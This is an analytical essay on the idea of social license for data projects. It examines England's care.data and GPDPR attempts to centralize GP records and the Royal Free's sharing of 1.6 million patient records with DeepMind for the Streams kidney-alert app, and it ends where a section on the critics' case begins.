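# Social license failures in data projects and what they predict for AI

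## What a social license is, and how to tell when one has been lost

A social license (in British spelling, social licence) is the acceptance that an activity needs from the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. No authority issues or records it. The term comes from the study of professions and from heavy industry, where companies with all their permits found that neighbors, customers or campaigners could still block a mine or a mill. Since about 2015, writers on health research have applied it to large collections of personal data, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers need large amounts of such data.

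The term "social license" entered the data field through care.data, a program to copy patients' records from family doctors in England to a central database. An act of Parliament authorized the program, but NHS England, which leads the country's National Health Service, suspended it in February 2014, within weeks of starting a public information campaign. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) concluded in *The social licence for research* that "legal authority does not necessarily command social legitimacy". Other data projects have met similar objections, and not all of them stopped. Comparing them requires a definition of social license precise enough to rule cases out.

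### Two origins

The American sociologist Everett Hughes described the older idea in his 1958 book *Men and Their Work*. He observed that an occupation exists partly because society lets its members do things that other people may not. A surgeon may cut people open, and a pharmacist may hand out substances that can kill. Hughes called this permission a license. Members of a licensed occupation usually go on to claim a mandate, the authority to tell everyone else how to behave and think in the matters their work touches.

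In *The Social Drama of Daily Work*, Schneewind (2024) describes how Chicago janitors in the mid-twentieth century sorted their tenants' garbage by hand. They could tell whose garbage it was from the discarded mail, so they learned many secrets, which their unwritten code forbade them to repeat or use. Schneewind argues that if janitors had broken this code, the whole occupation would have risked its license to come and go in the building. A general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who holds a patient's main record in the NHS, depends on the same sort of license, because patients disclose things on the understanding that the GP will keep them confidential.

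The second origin is corporate. Mining made the phrase "social license to operate" famous, but nobody has found who coined it. It is usually traced to James Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, who told World Bank officials in 1997 that the industry's problem was to obtain such a license. The year before, a dam holding back waste at a mine the company ran in the Philippines had failed, and the mud buried a village. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) shows that the phrase is older. It appears in an American doctoral thesis examined in November 1995, in a Shell director's speech of June 1996 and in remarks by the head of National Australia Bank that August, each time as if the audience already knew it. The Royal Society of Arts in London had used "licence to operate", without "social", in the same sense in an inquiry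 into the future of companies between 1993 and 1995. The inquiry's director told Vanclay that he had picked up the idea in 1992 from a former BP managing director, who described it as current in the extractive industries, so oil or mining executives may well have used some version of it early on.

For some time nobody defined "social license". Vanclay quotes a manager at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel who recalled in 1998 that colleagues had looked for a definition, found none and made up their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

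Hughes's license lets an occupation do more than ordinary people may do, while the corporate license obliges a company to do more than the law demands. Data projects tend to involve both. A doctor or teacher collects information under Hughes's kind of license, and then an agency or company asks to use it for something else, which raises the question of a corporate license. For *The social licence for data-intensive health research* (2021), Muller, Kalkman and colleagues searched the biomedical literature and found only nine publications that described the concept, some following Hughes and others the corporate usage. They combine these accounts to define a social license as society's permission to collect, use and share health data, which researchers hold because people trust them to act in line with the values and expectations of those the data describe. They also caution against treating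 it as a single permit for all future activities.

### Degrees of acceptance, and who can enforce it

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the mining industry, divided social license into four levels, usually drawn as a pyramid. At the lowest level, the community has withheld or withdrawn its license. A project reaches *acceptance* once it has legitimacy, meaning that it conforms to the community's established norms, legal and informal. It reaches *approval* once it also has credibility, meaning that people believe what the company tells them. The highest level, *psychological identification*, requires trust, meaning a willingness to risk loss through someone else's actions. Residents at that level regard the project as partly their own.

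The pyramid is mainly useful for separating people who tolerate a project from people who would defend it. Patients who have never objected to the sharing of their records are at the acceptance level at best, and many may not know that their records are shared. The pyramid is weaker as a description of how communities behave, because different groups in one town can be at different levels and a company can lose trust without dropping through each level in turn.

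*Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), a draft of an article published in 2004, examines why a profit-making firm would care about its social license, using 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Pulp mills were a demanding test because they smell, pollute rivers, and earn thin profits on a product that buyers choose largely on price, which leaves managers little money for voluntary measures. The researchers conducted about 70 interviews with mill managers, head offices, regulators and activists, and concluded that a firm operates under three licenses at once. The legal license consists of permits and statutes, the economic license of the demands of investors, lenders and customers, and the social license of the demands of neighbors, campaigners and the wider public.

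Most mills did more than the law required. The American and Canadian mills discharged, on average, a little over a third of what their permits allowed for two standard water pollutants. One mill spent $13 million on an odor control system that no law called for, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50 by the time of the interview. Managers said such spending protected them against bad publicity and the stricter rules that tend to follow it. The researchers could not measure social pressure, so the evidence on causes rests mainly on what managers told them. A comparison of two mills in the same American state, under the same regulators, offers some further evidence. One had an exemplary record and the other lagged, though the laggard seems to have had more money to spend. The exemplary mill stood on the waterfront of a sizable city, in view of downtown offices and several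 environmental groups, while the laggard was the main employer in a small company town, miles from the nearest large city.

Gunningham and colleagues also found that nobody can enforce a social license directly. Objectors have to work through the other two licenses, such as by organizing a boycott or pressing a regulator to act. If they can't do either, their disapproval may change nothing. One Canadian mill left unsightly effluent drying on a riverbank and ignored a local group's strong criticism, confident that the group had neither the political weight nor the scientific evidence to hurt it. Patients and pupils are often in a similar position, since few people will leave a hospital or a school over its data contracts. They have different ways to apply pressure, which depend on how data protection works.

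### Personal data and the conditions for using it

Most disputes over data projects concern *secondary use*, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Research on patients' treatment records is the standard example. A project can ask each person for consent first, or it can offer an *opt-out* and use the data unless the person objects. Researchers value opt-outs because they yield far more complete data, but opt-outs also count silence as agreement, even from people who never heard of the project.

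Data protection law in the UK and the European Union assigns responsibility through two roles. The *data controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and the *data processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. A hospital that pays a company to store its records is the controller, and the company is the processor. If the company starts using the records to build its own product, it is deciding on a purpose, so it becomes a controller, needs its own legal ground for that use, and owes patients an explanation.

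Many projects promise to use only *de-identified data*, which are records with names and other direct identifiers removed. This lowers the risk of identification but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million, and a nameless record shows that the patient has it and lives in a certain town of 50,000 people. A town that size has 0.05 patients with the disease on average, so a resident who has it is about 95 percent likely to be the only one. A neighbor or employer who knows of the diagnosis can find the record and read everything else in it, including an old psychiatric referral. If the record also gave a year of birth, that would remove most of the remaining doubt.

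Carter and colleagues asked what would make secondary use of health records acceptable to the public, and set three conditions:

- *Reciprocity.* People who contribute data expect it to improve the care of others, and expect the researchers to deal openly with them. It has to begin with communication in both directions, which a leaflet alone does not provide.
- *Non-exploitation.* Nobody should come away feeling used, or powerless over what happens to their information. Suspicion of commercial profit belongs here.
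- *Service of the public good.* Economic gain is compatible with this condition, provided people are confident that someone can hold the researchers to account.

Carter and colleagues call these conditions necessary and "hopefully sufficient". Their caution is fair because the conditions draw on earlier studies of people who had agreed to join a particular research project. Those volunteers relied less on the details of consent forms than on cues about safety, the institution's standing, and a sense that the work was worthwhile. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far these findings apply to a whole population whose records a government collects without asking each person. The conditions are better treated as a hypothesis to test on other cases.

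"Social license" can also mean either that people accept a project or that they ought to. *Social licence in health research* (2021), a short guide from Edinburgh Law School, uses the second sense. It holds that a license does not need everyone's agreement but does require "sufficiently strong and good reasons" for general support. What people ought to accept can differ from what they do accept. A badly governed project may run for years because nobody has noticed it, and a careful one may collapse over a false rumor. The Edinburgh standard is useful for judging whether a project deserves to go ahead, but actual acceptance matters more for predicting whether it will survive.

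### Is it only a slogan?

Critics have doubted the concept for as long as companies have used it. In November 1996, a columnist in *Investors Chronicle* noted that United Utilities, a British company, endorsed the principle of keeping a strong social license but was rarely out of public controversy. In *Social licence and mining*, Owen and Kemp (2013) revisit *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report on a mining industry that felt distrusted and under threat. They conclude that social license emerged as the industry's response to opposition and a means of securing its own future. They credit the term with drawing attention to social issues, but argue that it offers neither a shared plan for development nor a way to win back communities that have lost confidence, because companies still think first about risk to themselves.

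Defenders of the concept accept part of this. Vanclay holds that communities grant a social license and that companies cannot simply claim to have one. *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), makes the same point in arguing against treating it as public relations. For AI, The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (2025), written with the French development agency, proposes "social licensing" for the reuse of data from low- and middle-income countries. A community states which uses it will allow, and those preferences are then written into enforceable agreements using sample legal clauses. The report recommends pilots, and the approach has no results yet.

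A harder objection to answer is that if people decide whether a project had a social license only after seeing whether it survived, the term can't explain why it survived or collapsed. The data literature is open to this objection, since Carter and colleagues published their account of care.data eleven months after its suspension.

Researchers can test for a lost license by naming the signs in advance and then looking for them. Vanclay would object to any measurement because he regards the term as a metaphor, but his own rule makes it possible to test for loss, though hardly for possession. He holds that obvious protest shows there is no license, while a lack of protest does not show that there is one. IHRB agrees that the absence of a license is easier to observe than its presence. However, Vanclay's rule gives protest too much weight. Almost every large project attracts some protest, so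 almost none would have a license if that were enough to rule one out.

A stricter sign is *withdrawal*, when people or bodies that had tolerated a project refuse it and their refusal changes what happens. A petition, a hostile headline or a bad opinion poll is not enough by itself. Four other signs are enough, though each can be confused with something similar.

| Sign of withdrawal | What to look for | What can resemble it |
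|---|---|---|
| Mass opt-outs | So many people object that the data lose value, or that those in charge change the terms | A burst of objections after news coverage that leaves the data usable |
| Refusal by gatekeepers | People or bodies whose cooperation the project needs, such as family doctors, school districts or town councils, decline to give it | Delay through workload or missing equipment |
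| Loss of partners | A company, charity or funder leaves because of the objections | A contract that runs out, or a partner short of money |
| Political reversal | A minister or legislature takes back authority or funds already granted | A new government that cancels many programs at once |

There is no agreed threshold for calling opt-outs "mass opt-outs." A few dozen could ruin a rare disease registry, while a national database might still be usable after a million.

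### Three questions and four outcomes

Each of these cases needs separate questions about whether the project was lawful, whether the technology worked, and whether the public stopped it. The popular account is that all three are true, but any of them can be false.

In England, a project that uses health records has to comply with data protection legislation, the common law duty of confidentiality and the Human Rights Act, and it can comply with one while breaching another. An act of Parliament therefore does not settle whether the project is lawful. Regulators sometimes reach their findings years after the project began.

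*Did it work?* If a project ended before it launched, the entry should be "unknown". People, particularly supporters looking back on a lost project, can easily mistake promised benefits for demonstrated ones.

Working out what stopped a data project requires knowing who made the decision, when they made it, and whether the reason they gave fits the order of events. Objections and a cancellation in the same month may or may not have a common cause.

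The answers lead to one of four outcomes, illustrated here by older industrial cases. A project may have *stopped* because its license was withdrawn. In 1995 Shell had the British government's approval to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic, but gave up the plan after protests and a consumer boycott. A project may have *changed and continued*, like the mill that paid $13 million to control its smell. It may have *continued* unchanged, like the mill that left its effluent on the riverbank. This does not prove that people accepted the project, since they may have had no way to put pressure on it or known nothing about it. Or it may have *closed for other reasons*. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on a North Carolina mill, much of it to head off regulators and angry neighbors downstream, and then sold the mill in 1999 after pulp prices had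 fallen. Someone who knew only about the neighbors and the sale could easily assume that one led to the other.

Some cases are hard to classify because public pressure often acts through the law. Gunningham and colleagues describe an Australian regulator that seemed to prosecute a mill over its smell only when enough residents had complained. The mill had broken the law, but the complaints also helped get it punished. When a regulator or court ends a data project, the test is whether the same ruling would probably have come if nobody had objected. If so, the project failed on its legality. If not, the objectors stopped it by using the law.

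## care.data and its 2021 successor in England

England has twice tried to copy family doctors' records into one national database for planning and research. NHS England announced the first attempt, care.data, in 2013 and closed it in 2016. NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, announced the second, General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR), in May 2021 and shelved it within months. Both rested on powers granted by Parliament, but neither received any records, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

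### What care.data would have collected

Hospitals had sent data to a central body since 1989, first on inpatient stays, then on outpatient appointments from 2003 and emergency visits from 2007–08. These files, the Hospital Episode Statistics, contained no prescriptions or test results and did not cover GP care. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave the government a way to fill the gap. It set up the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), a public body that could require every GP practice to provide identifiable patient information, and NHS England could direct HSCIC to use that power.

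Presser, Hruskova and colleagues describe in *Care.data and access to UK health records* how the collection would have worked. Once a month, software would copy diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as blood pressure from each practice's computers. It would skip handwritten notes and a list of sensitive items, including HIV status, abortions, fertility treatment and criminal convictions. Each record would include the patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, which HSCIC needed to match it with the same person's hospital data.

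HSCIC would then release the linked data in three forms. Anyone could see averages for large groups. Approved analysts could obtain individual records with a code in place of the identifiers, so they could follow one unnamed person from clinic to clinic. HSCIC would release fully identifiable records only with the patient's consent, under a special legal exemption or in a public emergency. NHS bodies, universities, think tanks, drug companies and other private firms could apply, and a small committee, the Data Access Advisory Group, would review requests. HSCIC charged applicants to recover its costs.

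Carter and colleagues list six aims that NHS England gave care.data: supporting patients' choice, advancing customer services, promoting transparency, improving outcomes, increasing accountability, and helping the economy grow by attracting leading health researchers to England.

The medical case for care.data was good. The House of Commons Health Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) transcribes the hearing on February 25, 2014, at which Peter Weissberg, medical director of the British Heart Foundation, made that case to MPs. If a tenth of a population of 60 million take a drug that kills one in every 1,000 users, 6,000 people will die, and a clinical trial of ordinary size will probably miss the effect because it would see only a handful of extra deaths. Records covering the whole population would reveal it. Weissberg's real example was Vioxx, an arthritis drug that caused heart attacks for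 years before anyone made the connection. But an HSCIC director confirmed at the same hearing that care.data was approved only for commissioning, the planning and buying of health services, so its supporters were defending it with benefits it was not yet approved to deliver.

### How it came to a halt

HSCIC planned to begin extracting records in September 2013, and at first NHS England announced no plan to inform the public. In August, GPs received a letter giving them eight weeks to tell their patients. The 2012 Act required practices to hand over the data, but the Data Protection Act 1998 made each practice a data controller, with a duty to tell patients about any new use of their records. GPs therefore risked a complaint under the 1998 Act if they sent the records of patients who had never heard of care.data, and would break the 2012 Act if they refused. Chaand Nagpaul, who chaired the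 GPs' committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, told MPs that some doctors who wanted to upload data only with consent had received threats over breach of contract.

Some local committees representing GPs considered a boycott. They objected to the program itself as well as to the liability and workload. In a January 2014 survey of 400 GPs, 41 percent said they would opt their own records out, and 16 percent were undecided.

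After the GPs protested, NHS England agreed to a £2 million publicity campaign. Half of the money went on a leaflet, *Better information means better care*, which the Royal Mail was to deliver to 26.5 million households in January 2014. The leaflet had no opt-out form, although every patient had received a letter and an opt-out form for an earlier NHS database, the Summary Care Record. It mentioned care.data only when directing readers to a website. It explained the benefits of sharing data but left out the risks, although HSCIC had acknowledged a small risk that someone could re-identify patients with rare diseases. An independent oversight panel advised NHS England that the leaflet was unfit for purpose, but the text had already gone to the printers. Some copies arrived folded inside takeaway menus. In a BBC poll of 860 adults that February, 29 percent remembered receiving one.

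The opt-out was also faulty. Patients could register two kinds of objection. A *type 1* objection was supposed to stop identifiable information leaving the GP practice for anything except the patient's own care. A *type 2* objection was supposed to stop HSCIC passing on identifiable information it had gathered from any source, including hospitals. But according to NHS England's own privacy assessment, clinical data would still leave the records of people who had opted out. medConfidential, a campaign group of three people and some volunteers formed in 2013 to oppose care.data, found the passage and pressed the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to change the rule. He changed it in February 2014, the same week NHS England suspended the program for six months.

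On February 24 *The Daily Telegraph* reported that patients' hospital data had gone to the insurance industry. Under a 2012 contract, HSCIC's predecessor had released the data to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a not-for-profit body for people who calculate insurance risks. The health minister Daniel Poulter told MPs that the release had been legal at the time and that the 2012 Act now forbade such releases. MPs asked where they could read the new rules. The Act required HSCIC to publish a code of practice on confidential information, but HSCIC had not yet written it.

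The hearing transcript shows that the suspension came about a week before the insurance story, not after it as in Presser and colleagues' timeline. The story therefore cannot have caused the suspension, but it did make the program much harder to restart.

### Audits, pilots and closure

In March 2014 the press reported that a management consultancy, PA Consulting, had obtained the entire hospital dataset. In April HSCIC published an audit of its 2013 data releases, which had gone to 160 organizations, 56 of them private companies. HSCIC had supplied data with coded identifiers 347 times and identifiable data 75 times.

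Sir Nick Partridge, a non-executive director of HSCIC, then oversaw a review of all data releases by HSCIC and its predecessor since 2005. His report, published in June 2014, counted 3,059 releases and found lapses in the safeguards. One research program was still receiving identifiable records in 2014 without legal authority to hold them. Agreements with three reinsurance companies, which insure other insurers, ran until 2015 or 2016. By the time the report was published, Parliament had passed the Care Act 2014, which allowed the sharing of health data only where it would benefit health care. In July the BMA's annual meeting called for a halt to care.data. Doctors were divided, with hospital consultants tending to favor central data more than GPs did.

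NHS England tried to restart the program through pilots. In October 2014 it chose four areas (Leeds, Somerset, West Hampshire, and Blackburn with Darwen) with a total of 265 practices and two million patients. It planned to test letters, emails and text messages, and this time to write to every patient by name. The following January, NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) confirmed that no GP data had been transferred. The first pilot, in Blackburn with Darwen, was due to start in June 2015, but no practice there or elsewhere ever uploaded its records.

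NHS England closed care.data on July 6, 2016, the same day that Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on patient confidentiality, published a review of data security and consent. She recommended a new national opt-out but asked the government only to "consider the future of the care.data programme". *Medical Records* (2016), a written answer to Parliament from the Department of Health and Social Care, attributes the closure to her review and a second report published alongside it.

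A commentary in The Conversation suggested a less flattering motive for the closure. Ending care.data would let the government drop Hunt's 2013 promise that patients could keep their GP records out of the national database altogether. Caldicott proposed that GP records could go to HSCIC without consent, and that the opt-out would not cover collections required by law. The commentary gives no direct evidence of this motive, but officials did go straight back to work on a replacement.

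### How many people opted out

Published totals differ because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 700,000 | HSCIC's early 2015 estimate of the type 2 objections that it had not applied |
| More than 1.2 million (2.2 percent of patients) | Type 2 objections in April 2016, one per person |
| 1,461,877 | Type 1 codes in GP records in May 2016, where someone registered at two practices may count twice |

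The first two figures are for the same kind of objection, and the gap between them may reflect a low estimate, new objections or both. HSJ's *HSCIC publishes fresh data on people opting out of Care.data* reported that HSCIC could not match the type 1 list with the type 2 list. The number of people who objected in some way is therefore between about 1.2 million, if the lists overlapped almost completely, and 2.7 million, if they did not overlap.

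GPs had been recording type 2 objections since the start of 2014, but HSCIC applied none of them until April 29, 2016. According to Digital Health's *Delay to 700,000 patient opt-outs* (2015), HSCIC told MPs that it had not expected so many objections and lacked the staff and systems to process them. It also told them that officials had worded the objection so broadly that applying it could have cut people off from parts of their own care, such as bowel cancer screening, electronic prescriptions and hospital referrals. HSCIC also could not legally collect the objections from GPs' computers until the health secretary directed it to, which he did on April 14, 2016. MPs had at first heard that the problem affected 100 people, according to National Health Executive, a trade magazine.

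In November 2015 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that HSCIC's delay had breached the first principle of the Data Protection Act, which requires fair and lawful processing. Digital Health's *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* (2015) reported the finding and a new deadline, which HSCIC also missed. In April 2016 HSCIC signed a formal undertaking to put matters right. medConfidential complained that HSCIC was still giving out the hospital data of people who had objected. The dispute was over whether those files were anonymous enough to fall outside the undertaking. In February 2017 the regulator decided to take no further action.

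Carter and colleagues, writing before these findings, called the activities behind care.data "perfectly lawful". That is true of the power to collect GP records, but not of HSCIC's treatment of people who had opted out, whose hospital data it went on sharing for two years.

The opt-outs did not stop care.data, although people often say they did. The GP magazine Pulse (2026) wrote that the scheme "was suspended in 2016 after more than a million patients opted out", but it was suspended in February 2014, before anyone had counted the opt-outs. Losing the records of 2.2 percent of patients would still have left a usable national database. The opt-out rate was above 13 percent in Oldham and as low as 0.2 percent elsewhere, so some local figures would have been less accurate than the national ones.

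### Competing explanations

Carter and colleagues trace the trouble to three failures. Care.data lacked what they call *warrants of trust*, signs that reassure people a request is legitimate, such as the consent form in a clinical trial. The program offered an unaddressed leaflet instead. It also broke with what patients expect of GPs by legally requiring them to pass on, every month, information that patients had given them in confidence. Its value to the public was in doubt because its aims mixed better care with economic growth, and nobody had settled which companies could use the data.

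Poulter, a health minister, told MPs that the program was sound and that the recent trouble came from how NHS England had communicated it. The leaflet was poor, but Sharmila Nebhrajani, who led the Association of Medical Research Charities and wanted the database to succeed, told the same hearing that NHS England was trying to explain something it had not yet decided. It was unclear who could use the data and what would happen to copies already in researchers' hands when a patient withdrew. An honest leaflet in January 2014 would have had to include the fact that opting out did not keep clinical data in the practice. Poor communication explains why so few people knew about care.data, but the GPs and campaigners who knew most about it were the ones who opposed it.

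The sale of data is a better rival explanation. Drug companies and insurers had obtained hospital data for years, and the disclosures in spring 2014 gave people good reason to doubt HSCIC's promises. NHS England had already suspended the program by then, which limits how much the sales can explain, but they account well for the failure to revive it.

The NHS had collected hospital data centrally for 25 years, and it continued to do so after the scandal over their release. Care.data would have collected less sensitive information than some hospital files contain, but it collapsed. One difference is that patients confide in a GP over many years, which supports Carter and colleagues' point about expectations. Another is that GP records have custodians who can resist. Every practice in England would have had to cooperate every month, and Nagpaul's committee, which represented GPs across the UK,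 could speak for them all. Hospital patients had no comparable body between them and the database. The evidence cannot fully separate the effects of these two differences, because GPs had interests of their own. At the hearing where Nagpaul spoke of patients' trust, he also asked for legal protection for doctors.

There is less evidence that the wider public withdrew the license. Most people did not remember the leaflet, and about 98 percent never registered a type 2 objection. Nebhrajani cited a poll in which 80 percent said they would like researchers to have access to their data. Gatekeepers and a few campaigners withdrew the license while most patients had no opinion.

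Carter and colleagues cite Scotland as evidence that a different approach was possible. Scottish researchers and officials worked within existing law, consulted the public, and chose among consent, anonymization and official authorization for each proposal to link data. The comparison is encouraging, but approving one project at a time is a much smaller request than copying every GP record in England.

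### The second attempt

In 2021 officials described GPDPR as "a new system, designed over the last three years". The program's board minutes, which campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests, show a longer history. medConfidential's *GPDPR's evolution in their own words* (2022) reprints extracts. The campaigners chose the extracts and added hostile comments, but the quotations come from official documents. In October 2016, three months after care.data closed, a board met in the old board's usual slot and approved the minutes of the previous meeting as its own.

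The minutes suggest that officials understood much of what had gone wrong. They expected "flare ups in the media" and planned to try the system with a limited number of practices before going national. In January 2020, the National Data Guardian's representatives and Understanding Patient Data, a group that works on public attitudes to health data, advised them to approach GPs and their staff first, then patients, and only then move data. Officials also drew a more cosmetic lesson, noting that HSCIC's change of name to NHS Digital was "very important".

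The program still lacked GPs' support. In 2018 the BMA would not discuss the new dataset because NHS Digital was passing patients' non-clinical details to the Home Office for immigration enforcement. In March 2020 officials agreed to leave practices alone until the pandemic emergency was over. That September NHSX, the government unit in charge of health technology, told the program to deliver by the end of the financial year. The board dropped the pilot and planned to load 1 percent of the data each day for 100 days. It listed as a risk that the program would become "visible in the public space" once officials published a legal notice. In December, weeks before the intended start, the minutes recorded that "formal support with the profession has still not been attained".

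After a delay, NHS Digital announced the collection in May 2021. It would begin in July in every practice in England, according to *GP Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)* by the patients' group use MY data. Patients had at most two months to hear of the plan and object, and GPs had protested in 2013 that about the same amount of time was too short. Patients also faced two opt-outs again. The national data opt-out, which had replaced type 2 objections in 2018 on Caldicott's recommendation, did not apply to collections required by law. Anyone who wanted their records to stay at the practice had to know about type 1 objections and ask their GP to register one.

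Patients, GPs and campaigners objected, and many people opted out. Official figures show the rise only over a longer period, from 2.4 percent of patients with a type 2 objection in March 2018 to 5.4 percent, or 3.6 million people, with a national opt-out by November 2024. Some of that increase came from later disputes, including the one over the American company Palantir. A minister told Parliament in 2026 that type 1 objections were still not counted.

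Opting out is also an imperfect measure of hostility. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* found that 64 percent of people who said they had opted out were confident in the NHS's protections for their data, compared with 52 percent of everyone surveyed. The opt-outs were self-reported, and the survey found fewer among women than among men, the reverse of the official statistics. Even so, it suggests that many people who opt out are careful, use the NHS a good deal and want control over their data.

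Ministers postponed the launch and then attached conditions to it. NHS Digital's *About the GPDPR programme* promised that collection would begin only when:

- the BMA, the Royal College of General Practitioners and the National Data Guardian were satisfied with the arrangements;
- researchers could analyze the data inside a secure NHS computer system, without copying it or taking it away;
- NHS Digital could delete data it had already collected from anyone who later opted out;
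- more people knew about the collection.

The second and third conditions answered complaints from 2014. Phil Booth of medConfidential had proposed then that the NHS keep a single copy of the data, check every question researchers wanted to ask of it, and check the answers before releasing them. Nebhrajani had explained that nobody could withdraw a patient's data from a file a researcher already held. HSCIC had to trust each recipient's promises, and the Partridge review found failings in that arrangement. The NHS has since adopted the single-copy model more widely, under the name *secure data environment*. The model prevents uncontrolled copies, but somebody still has to decide who may use the data and why. NHS Digital ruled out marketing, insurance and any "solely commercial purpose".

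The first condition was the larger concession. In 2013 the law compelled GPs to take part, and those who resisted received warnings. In 2021 the government gave GPs' representatives something close to a veto. Officials could have learned this lesson in 2014, but they applied it only after they had repeated the short notice, skipped the pilot and gone ahead without the doctors' agreement.

### Where GP records stand in 2026

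The conditions were never fully met, and GPDPR, unlike care.data, has faded away without a formal ending. Its budget fell by 75 percent in one year, which HSJ's *All General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) articles* describes as making the ministers' commitments unachievable. NHS Digital withdrew the legal notices that would have required practices to send data. In October 2025 NHS England's *Retire GP Data for Planning and Research Standard* (2025) removed the technical standard that software suppliers had to follow, so practices' systems no longer need to be able to send the data.

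The government has since turned to the law again with its Health Bill, published in May 2026. The Bill would create a single patient record for each person in England, combining GP, hospital and eventually social care records. The stated purpose is direct care, such as letting emergency doctors see a patient's GP record. Understanding Patient Data (2026) notes that the Bill creates no new powers for research or commercial access, but that the same infrastructure could later support research, planning and AI development. The government is also reviewing the national opt-out.

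GPs would lose much of the control that let them resist before. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice is currently the data controller for its patients' records and decides what to share. The Bill would require practices to supply data, with penalties for refusing, and Pulse reported that NHS England did not consider it appropriate for GPs to be the controllers of the new record. The BMA said that the government had sidelined GPs in designing it. Its GPs' committee has promised to keep reminding patients of their right to opt out until it receives assurances about safeguards. The Bill was still before Parliament on December 1, 2026, when PoliticsHome published *The single patient record must have trust built into it*.

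## The Royal Free, DeepMind and the Streams kidney alert

In the autumn of 2015, while NHS England was still trying to restart care.data through local pilots, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The trust is a public body in north London that runs the Royal Free, Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence firm that Google had bought the year before, received the records for Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing.

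The regulator found that the hospital had failed to comply with data protection law, the evidence that Streams helped patients is mixed, and the app stayed in use for more than five years after the ruling. The case therefore does not fit the popular account, in which objections halt a lawful and effective project.

### A standard rule on a phone

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, often brought on by infection, dehydration or a drug that harms the kidneys. It affects up to 15 percent of adults admitted to British hospitals. Staff detect it with a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys stop clearing it. In June 2014 NHS England told hospitals to install a standard algorithm that compares each new creatinine result with the patient's earlier ones and flags a suspicious rise. Kidney specialists and biochemists had agreed on the algorithm,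 which is a fixed decision tree and does not learn from the records it processes.

Streams applied that rule. The fullest account of the app comes from a High Court judge, Williams (2023), in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*, who drew largely on witness statements by Cían Hughes, a doctor who had helped build it. Selected clinicians carried dedicated iPhones, on which the app alerted them when the rule flagged a patient and displayed the information they needed to act. According to *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*, a study of how staff experienced the system, this included a graph of the patient's creatinine, past diagnoses and warnings of life-threatening complications. Clinicians had previously gathered such details by hand from several computer systems.

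DeepMind did plan to use machine learning. In October 2015 it asked an NHS ethics committee to approve a study of whether a learned model could predict kidney injury and other deterioration better than the national algorithm. DeepMind said that algorithm could miss cases, misjudge their severity and flag patients who were well. The committee approved the study in November, but it never went ahead.

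### What the hospital handed over

Researchers at University College London had been developing a similar warning system. When their project ended in 2015, the university and the Royal Free approached DeepMind, and on September 29 the hospital signed an eight-page agreement with Google UK Limited. The agreement, which did not rule out artificial intelligence, covered kidney alerts and a platform called Patient Rescue that would offer detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems".

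The Royal Free already had a live data feed to the university, and in October it switched the feed to DeepMind. Each time staff admitted, moved, tested or discharged a patient, the feed could carry the person's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, along with test results and sometimes a clinician's typed notes. The hospital also sent up to four years of past records, including coded diagnoses and procedures. Some of the blood tests came from GP clinics that used the hospital's laboratories, so some people in the data may never have been patients at the hospital. DeepMind kept everything on its own servers in a British data center, separate from other Google data. Nobody asked the patients for permission or told them their data was being shared.

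DeepMind announced its work with the Royal Free in February 2016 without saying how many records it held. *New Scientist* revealed the scale on April 29, and in May the hospital pointed out that patients could opt out. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) notes that this was seven months after the agreement.

### Did testing count as care?

Under English law, a hospital may share a patient's records without asking when this supports that patient's own treatment. A surgeon who hands a patient over to a ward nurse also passes on the notes, and everyone assumes that the patient agrees. This is implied consent for *direct care*. For other purposes, a hospital needs explicit consent or another legal route, such as section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, under which the health secretary can approve the use of confidential records without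 consent. The Royal Free relied on implied consent and did not apply for that approval.

Its medical director, Stephen Powis, defended this in the Royal Free's *Request for information* (2016), a letter to the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, written with DeepMind's help. He argued that clinicians would use Streams at the bedside, unlike a tool for researching whole populations. He said the app needed everyone's history because nobody could know who would arrive next with failing kidneys, and an old transplant or a previous kidney injury could change the treatment. He also argued that existing NHS systems could not supply the information in the same way, and that hospitals had to test any new clinical software on real records before they could trust it.

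Caldicott accepted that careful testing was necessary but rejected the legal argument. In October 2016 she pointed out to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that clinicians were not yet using Streams to treat anyone, and suggested that the hospital consider taking the data back. That December she told Powis, in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), that developing a technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. She also said that implied consent is valid only if it matches what patients would reasonably expect, and she thought they would not have expected this use of their data. In a February 2017 letter, which leaked that May, she described any part Streams had played in care during the tests as "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer".

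According to Hughes, DeepMind built Streams and first tested it on invented patients. Hospital clinicians then compared its alerts with their own diagnoses of real people, in several short periods from December 2015. Hughes said they opened the records of 200 to 300 patients. If that is right, strangers looked at far fewer records than the figure of 1.6 million suggests, but it is also harder to see why the test needed so many.

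### The critics' case and the ruling

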